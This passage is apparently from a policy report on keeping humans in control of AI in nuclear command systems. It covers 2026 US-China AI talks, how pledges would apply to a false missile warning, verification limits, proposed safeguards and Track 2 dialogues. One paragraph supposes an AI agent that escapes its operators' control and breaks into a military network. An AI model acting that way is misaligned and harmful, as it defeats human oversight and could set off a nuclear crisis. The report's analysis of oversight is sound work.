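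Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Kimball urged the two presidents to open high-level talks on reducing nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. The measures they announced were more modest. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Its only item that mentions nuclear weapons is about Iran.

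The White House gave a similar account but used different terms. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration prefers to "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the Chinese list still calls the new forum the AI Dialogue, while the American side calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The administration uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the American name, though it could mislead, does not limit the talks to future machines cleverer than people.

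An incident channel might help if an AI agent that had escaped its operators' control broke into a military network and the other side mistook this for a deliberate attack. But the Chinese list does not define an incident or specify who would answer. The two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. If completed, it may be more useful than the channel for reducing nuclear risk, since officers could use it whether software or people had caused the alarm. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

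### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Putin joined them for a three-way meeting the same day. The results are easy to confuse because one text deals with nuclear weapons, another deals with AI, and an American official later spoke about AI in military decisions generally.

The three-way declaration is the text that covers nuclear weapons, and it does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which the White House also published. Three of the declaration's four points deal with United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. ABC News' *China and Russia say they and US agree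 on UN reforms* (2026) reported the same commitment to talks.

In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine soon afterwards, and Washington broke off a dialogue on strategic stability that had met three times under Biden. The leaders' shared statement did not keep their officials talking once relations collapsed.

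China gave one small sign that it might be more willing to talk than before. In remarks that Xinhua released before the meeting, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, as Chinese leaders usually do. But the Arms Control Association noted that he did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China joins arms control. Trump told Fox News the same morning that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to its build-up, and that this was hard for him. One omission is weak evidence, particularly as Trump's account suggests that China still holds to the condition in private.

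Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying at the meeting that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This official Chinese account does not record an agreement on the point, and it does not mention military AI or nuclear weapons.

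Bessent went further the next day. According to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions and, later in the interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

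These three versions differ in scope. The first covers every military decision, but only those that a machine makes. If software advises and a president decides, the machine has arguably made no decision, and the sentence doesn't apply. The second and third cover only major actions. This includes nuclear use by implication, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in any of the words Reuters quoted.

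The evidence for a shared commitment is also weaker than it was in 2024, when both governments reported the same sentence about nuclear weapons. This time Bessent, a cabinet member, described the understanding in a television interview, while the Chinese account of the meeting contains a general remark about AI. The two accounts are compatible, and Xi may well have agreed to everything Bessent described, but an American diplomat could not use the Chinese readout to hold China to the Shenzhen understanding. The headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), published more than a week later, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

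If the understanding is real, it adds to the Biden–Xi statement by including conventional strikes, which can also start a nuclear crisis. An agreement that no machine may order such a strike alone would remove one possible cause of an unintended war. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the understanding in writing.

### How the promises would apply to a false warning

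The differences are easiest to see in a single case. Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data and falsely reports that missiles are on their way to the United States. The president has six minutes, believes the warning and orders a launch. Crews check the order and fire.

Whether anyone has broken a promise depends on how the warning reached the president. There are at least three possibilities:

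1. The program's assessment goes straight into the president's briefing, and no officer reviews it.
2. An officer approves the assessment first, but sees only the program's conclusion and has no time to look behind it.
3. An officer compares the assessment with the raw sensor data, has the authority to reject it, and wrongly decides that it is right.

The table applies the wording of each declaration to each version, as if every government had made every promise. The verdicts are interpretations of that wording, and a government's lawyers might read it differently.

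| Wording | No officer reviews the warning | Officer approves without checking | Officer checks and is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 joint paper | Broken | Unclear | Kept |
| 2024 US clause on positive human actions | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Biden–Xi statement | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Resolution 80/23 | Unclear | Unclear | Kept |
| Russia's 2026 report | Unclear | Unclear | Kept |
| US 2026 report | Broken | Probably kept | Kept |
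| Bessent's account of Shenzhen | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Every version is consistent with the Biden–Xi statement, the 2024 clause and Bessent's account, because a person decided and other people carried out the order. None of the three covers what happens before the president gives the order, so a government could hand all missile warning to software and still keep all three promises.

The 2022 paper and the American report of 2026 both forbid the first version, since judging a warning is part of informing the president. They may differ on the second. An officer who has to approve the assessment is in the loop, which seems to be enough for the 2026 report. The 2022 paper also requires control, and an officer who has no means of questioning an assessment arguably doesn't control it. The second version is also the closest to the failure that Rautenbach feared.

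The resolution is harder to apply. It probably means that a machine must not decide to use nuclear weapons, in which case the program did not violate it. But a warning that automatically sets off the conference calls leading to the president could also be said to "initiate" a decision. Human oversight could mean only that people tested the system last year and can switch it off, or it could require them to review its output during the crisis. The Assembly left nuclear-weapon states to implement the idea through their own policies.

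The third version breaks none of the promises, although it ends in the same catastrophe. No pledge about human control, however well worded, can guarantee that the human will be right, and people can make the same mistake without AI. The lack of such a guarantee limits what even the best of these texts could achieve, and it is a reason to care about independent sensors and training as well as pledges.

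Most of the texts also don't cover the steps before nuclear use. When two planning tools react to each other's missile movements and alerts, as in the naval standoff imagined earlier, neither government has yet decided to use a nuclear weapon, so the Biden–Xi statement does not apply. The 2022 paper applies only if a tool's recommendation counts as informing a later decision on use. Resolution 80/23 is broader because it covers the whole command system, as is the Russian report, which covers nuclear weapons in general, but both are among the vaguest of the texts. Bessent's version might apply to a large alert if both governments regarded it as a major military action, but they could easily dispute that during a crisis.

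This suggests a more precise goal than another affirmation of human control for a donor who wants to work on declarations. China has accepted human control of the decision, and the United States has twice accepted a human role in informing it. Persuading China to accept a human role in informing the decision too, in words that also require control, would extend the promise to warning systems, where the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 arose. This would be harder to negotiate because China would be making a promise about a warning system it keeps secret.

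Four nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, made none of the national or joint statements in the first table. Horowitz thought automation might tempt North Korea and possibly Pakistan.

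## Whether human control can be defined, checked and put into practice

Nuclear-armed states broadly accept that people should control nuclear decisions. In 2025, Su and colleagues compared official statements, policy documents and expert writing from these states and found no shared definition of that control. One government may mean a human in the loop, while another may mean a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. The term "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) also varies in meaning. In China it refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American term also covers the infrastructure for planning, making decisions and directing forces, so two governments could both promise to keep people in control of NC3 but have different systems in mind.

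More than 60 countries, including Pakistan but not China, backed a 2024 summit document that repeats the 2022 American, British and French promise on human control, according to Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. None of these countries has fully spelled out which actions a person must take.

States have argued about human control for longer in talks on autonomous conventional weapons, which began in 2014. Russia rejects the idea of "meaningful" control and any discussion of degrees of human involvement. Britain thinks the right amount of control depends on the weapon and the setting. The United States prefers to speak of "appropriate levels of human judgment", partly because nobody can keep constant control of a weapon between launch and impact. The United States applies a stricter standard to nuclear weapons,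 but other governments may not make the same distinction. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because his forces had not yet fully studied the technology. He gave a reason to wait, which leaves open what Russia would do once the technology improved.

Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object because they want more restraint, not less. They fear that a rule about human control would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Su and colleagues report that such doubts led the United States to drop the sentence on nuclear weapons from its 2023 declaration.

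### What a person needs in order to be in control

A 2024 United Nations report summarising states' views on autonomous weapons offers a practical starting point. Operators should have enough information about the weapon and the situation, and be able to use their judgment, limit or change the task, and interrupt the system or switch it off. In a missile warning centre, an officer would need evidence that did not come through the warning program, enough time to compare it with the warning, and the authority to reject the warning. If the officer lacks any one of these, they can approve a warning, and a president can approve a launch based on it, without either having exercised control.

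Drills could measure whether human approval affects decisions. Suppose two warning centres both require an officer's approval, and inspectors secretly insert 20 false alarms and 20 simulated attacks into each centre's exercises. Officers at the first centre reject 18 of the false alarms and confirm 19 of the attacks, while officers at the second approve all 40 warnings. Both centres have a human in the loop, but removing the officers from the second would not have changed the results of its exercises.

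The result would apply only to the conditions of the drill. The Federation of American Scientists' June 2025 policy memo, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, recommends testing operators when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. It warns that automation bias can leave the person who is meant to make the final decision merely watching the machine make it. This could happen even if the written procedure stayed the same.

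Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop worried that people who rely on software gradually lose the ability to work without it. An officer who has not interpreted raw radar data for five years may have the authority to overrule the program but no good basis for doing so. Regular training with the software switched off would help.

An enemy could also target the people directly. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington. They describe "mass microtargeting", in which AI sorts commercial data to pick out large numbers of individuals and sends each a tailored message that no one else might ever see. An officer whose phone had shown convincing reports that war had begun would be less likely to doubt a missile warning an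 hour later.

### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

A requirement for human control would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles because it applies to software. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and under New START inspectors could visit bases to check the declared numbers. Building hundreds of missiles also takes years, so a state that cheated would have trouble hiding it. Software is not visible to satellites, and a military can copy it in minutes and replace it as soon as the inspectors leave. The same program might also run in two modes, one that waits for an officer's approval and one that does not, and an observer outside the building could not tell which was in use.

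Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable that nuclear inspections can work because only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon. Inspectors can therefore account for the material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has defined how much of it is significant. Some people propose tracking the computing power behind AI in a similar way. Panda thinks this comparison has serious limits because an AI system's danger also depends on its data, training and design. Tracking computing power would be even less useful for NC3, since a program that sorts infrared signals may not need a large data centre.

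Inspectors could in principle examine the program, then use a cryptographic fingerprint to check that the installed program was the one they had examined. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors would still have to trust the computer that calculated the fingerprint, and the fingerprint would not show whether officers ever question the program's output.

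States also have a strong reason to refuse verification. To convince a rival that its officers could catch a false alarm, a state would have to reveal how its system distinguishes warheads from decoys and where it tends to fail. The rival could use that information to fool the system.

### Safeguards and how they would work

The lack of verification matters less here than in arms control, where a state that gives up missiles may be worse off if its rival secretly keeps its own. A state that makes its warning system less prone to false alarms is safer even if its rival does nothing. The exception is a safeguard that slows retaliation, which a government afraid of a surprise attack might refuse to adopt alone.

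The answers in this table are judgments about how each proposal would work in practice.

| Safeguard | Can one state adopt it alone? | Could a rival confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| No connection between warning software and launch authority | Yes | No, without access to secret networks |
| No AI selection of nuclear targets | Yes | Not in war plans, and only partly in uncrewed weapons |
| Fail-safe review | Yes | Only that it took place, if the state publishes a summary |
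| Risk assessment before adoption | Yes | The method, if published, but not the results |
| Thresholds for integration | Yes | The limits, if published, but not whether the state keeps to them |
| Published national policy | Yes | The text, but not the practice |
| Incident reporting | Yes at home; a channel to a rival needs both | That the channel works, and sometimes that an incident happened |
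| Exchanges between militaries | No | Only conduct that it can observe |

The 2025 workshop report recommends keeping AI out of the most sensitive parts of NC3, such as launch authority. Warning software would show its assessment to officers, who would pass it on by voice, and the equipment that authenticates and sends launch orders would accept no data from the warning network. An intruder who took over the warning software could not use it to send an order. If Russia's Perimeter system still works as its designers described, Russia would have to change it to meet this rule, because Perimeter's sensors help determine when a crew gains the authority to fire. Even with this separation, a false warning could still persuade a president, because the officers would pass it on.

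A rule against AI choosing nuclear targets would extend a principle from the debate on conventional weapons, in which the International Committee of the Red Cross wants people to keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets. In American nuclear planning, people at Strategic Command and other military commands already nominate, vet and select targets, and the defence secretary approves the plans. The rule would be difficult to apply to lists ranked by software. If a program ranks 500 sites and planners accept the top 50, the program has in effect chosen the targets. A workable rule might require planners to justify each target with evidence other than its rank.

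Su and colleagues also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. They consider it an achievable early goal because no state is thought to operate one. A state could evade the ban by calling a nuclear drone conventional, so the ban might have to cover every vehicle that can carry either kind of weapon. A rival could see that a drone had no crew but not whether software chose its target.

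The United States carried out a fail-safe review in 2022. Su and colleagues want any future review to cover failures of AI models and threats to information security. Reviewers might trace a false signal from the satellite to the president and look for every point where someone could stop it. They might find that the same program interprets both the satellite and the radar data. Publishing the general lesson would let other governments check their own systems for the same fault. Su and colleagues see a precedent in past cooperation over permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code.

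A formal risk assessment would come before the military adopted a system. Participants in the 2025 workshop knew of no American process or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into NC3. The June 2025 memo proposes that Strategic Command, DARPA, the warhead agency NNSA and two Pentagon policy offices write a standard assessment, and that Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office carry it out. They would measure how often a model generates false content in realistic conditions, how well operators supervise it, and how both perform under simulated attacks. The memo also proposes adding DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which endorses military requirements for nuclear weapons, because the council lacks members who focus on AI.

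This plan would give Strategic Command a large part in judging tools it wants to use, so an independent reviewer with the right clearances would make the results more credible. The workshop report also proposes that reviewers compare each tool with changes in doctrine or organisation, or with simpler technology.

Thresholds are limits that a system must not cross. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan suggest clear red lines for how much AI states bring into nuclear systems, and what type. One obvious threshold is a maximum error rate, but it may be impossible to prove that a program meets it. If a program raises a false alarm for a share *p* of harmless events, the chance that it gets through *n* such events without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the true share is below *p*, testers need about 3 ÷ *p* harmless events in a row without a false alarm.

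For a limit of one in 100,000, that means about 300,000 harmless events. In the earlier example, satellites recorded 10,000 such events a year, so the test would need 30 years of data. To show with the same confidence that the program catches at least 99% of attacks, testers would need 299 detections in a row, all of simulated attacks. The calculation also assumes that future events will resemble those in the test, and an enemy would try to make them differ. A rule based on function, such as requiring the independent second source discussed earlier, would be easier to apply.

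The 2026 roundtable report warns of "function creep". A commander might first use a language model to summarise maintenance records, then ask it which missiles are ready, and later ask which strike options those missiles allow. No single step would look like a decision to put AI into nuclear planning. The report proposes "firebreaks", which would require new review, testing and authorisation before a tool is used for a riskier function.

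Su and colleagues propose that each nuclear-armed state publish its strategy for using AI, perhaps with the UN Security Council endorsing the commitments. A rival could not check whether a government followed its published policy, but its own legislators might be able to. The 2026 roundtable report suggests that Congress use oversight and reporting requirements to reinforce limits on AI. Members with security clearances could also ask for the results of drills like those described above. China and Russia have no comparably independent legislature, so their published policies would reveal less about what they actually do.

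Within a country, incident reports could prompt military commands to check their own software after another command's failure. Between rivals, they could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue warned that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The incident channel that the two countries announced in September might help in such a case. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a "habit of talking", which makes sense because officials are more likely to believe a call from someone they have dealt with over smaller incidents.

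Militaries could also exchange information without negotiating. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that each side regularly explain how it identifies, assesses and reduces a particular risk that both recognise. Officers could describe how they train people to question an automated warning without revealing anything about their sensors, though neither side would know what the other had left out.

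Rules about observable behaviour are easier to check. Su and colleagues point to the US–Soviet agreements on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). A modern version might keep AI-guided underwater drones away from missile submarines. A navy that detected a drone too close to its submarine would know that the other side had broken the rule, but complaining might reveal the submarine's location.

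### What the funded projects have produced

The Institute for Security and Technology's April 2025 workshop identified a lack of certification methods, as well as a need for shared definitions and for war games that test decision-support tools under stress. In December, the institute announced four working groups that aim to produce recommendations for the Pentagon, Strategic Command, other nuclear-armed governments and AI companies. The announcement describes plans, so it is evidence of a meeting and a research programme but not of any new standard.

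More than 60 people attended the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026, a year after its smaller workshop. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Donald Bacon both gave their views there. The project's recommendations also became more specific. The 2025 report recommended "explicit guidelines and metrics" and meaningful human control. The 2026 report added the firebreaks against function creep and proposed testing the human and the software together as a team, partly because models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others.

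Participants in 2026 also said that policymakers often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules, while AI developers know little about nuclear operations. The project may have helped to narrow this gap in knowledge. But the report offers its policy options for discussion, and individual participants do not necessarily endorse them.

The Firebreaks project started from the view that earlier recommendations had been "tentative and scattershot". According to the European Leadership Network, the team will test its proposed measures in tabletop exercises set in the United States, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. If the team then drops the proposals that fail, the remaining set will be more useful to officials than another long list.

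A November 2026 paper from Perry World House launches a project to find measures that China, different American leaders and other nuclear powers might accept. The paper is also an early output of the project, since it argues for seeking such measures.

None of these documents reports that a government changed a rule because of the project. The American promise to keep a human in the loop is not evidence of such a change, because most of the sentence in the 2026 national report had already appeared in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, before Longview or the Future of Life Institute funded this work. Most of the projects are less than two years old and military procurement is slow, so it is too early to call them failures. Better evidence of influence would be a contract that requires separate software for two warning sensors, or a new testing requirement in defence legislation that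 officials traced to one of these reports.

### Whether AI talks can advance where arms control is stuck

Perry World House (2026) doubts that the Cold War treaty model, designed for two superpowers, can be adapted to three. It argues that concern about AI has created momentum for cooperation, and that talks about nuclear risk could "piggyback" on that momentum.

The paper answers two common objections to an agreement between governments. The first is that AI changes quickly, but armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. The second is that private companies develop much of the technology. This complicates any agreement, but it also means that some testing methods are already public, and two governments could refer to a public test without discussing a secret program.

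The argument about speed is convincing for the design of a warning centre, which may stay in service for decades, but less so for software inside it that engineers can update every month. Public tests would give two militaries common terms, but neither could confirm the other's score.

China is willing to discuss AI but not limits on its warheads, which gives some support to the argument that AI talks can go further than arms control. In November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) described the new AI dialogue and incident channel as moving forward, but these are the easiest steps because neither requires a government to reveal or give up a capability. A joint statement that officers must be able to check a missile warning against independent evidence would support the argument much more strongly.

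Ryan Hass, a former White House official who directs Brookings' China centre, called the Biden administration's only formal AI dialogue with China "shambolic". In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda, and momentum around AI did not make up for the poor preparation.

### Whether outside dialogue contributed to the Biden–Xi statement

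The best-documented case for outside influence is the Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019, when trust between the two governments was low. The teams discussed how militaries identify targets, test systems and comply with international law. They found they lacked common definitions and published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024. Three months later, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. APR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never made that statement before.

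Participants and supporters differ in how firmly they link the dialogue to the presidents' decision. At a January 2025 webinar, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said that keeping humans in control of launch decisions had emerged as an area of agreement in the talks, and that he was proud the presidents had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped to fund the dialogue, credited the glossary with the progress. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes the strongest claim, that the dialogue laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision.

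Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University was more cautious at the same webinar. Xiao said the dialogue had met its original aim of building understanding among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and somewhat limited.

The unofficial talks could plausibly have had influence. Kahl, who led the American team, had been the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden, so he knew the people who would receive the team's ideas. The talks also gave Chinese specialists years to consider a principle that their government had not yet stated publicly. If the official talks were as badly prepared as Hass says, the unofficial ones may have been the better place to work through that principle.

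But the two governments could also have reached the same result without the dialogue. The United States had adopted the principle by 2022, so it did not need persuading. Before Biden met Xi in November 2023, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Breaking Defense, in *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the commitment. Xi could have agreed because the United States kept asking for a commitment that required China to give up little.

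The sequence of events fits both explanations, and both could be partly true. No one has proven that, without the dialogue, China would have refused, agreed later or accepted weaker wording. Testimony from officials would be good evidence, as would a draft of the statement that used language from the talks.

Such evidence may never appear, because governments that can deny any connection with Track 2 talks can also decline to credit them. The same deniability makes the talks useful. David Edelman, a former American official who has taken part in the dialogue for seven years, said in Geneva that it lets people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability".

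Proof that this dialogue mattered would not show that the grantmakers' money made a difference. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as its funders. Founders Pledge has linked its own support for US–China dialogues to the Biden–Xi statement, but it would need evidence about the particular talks it paid for to establish that link.
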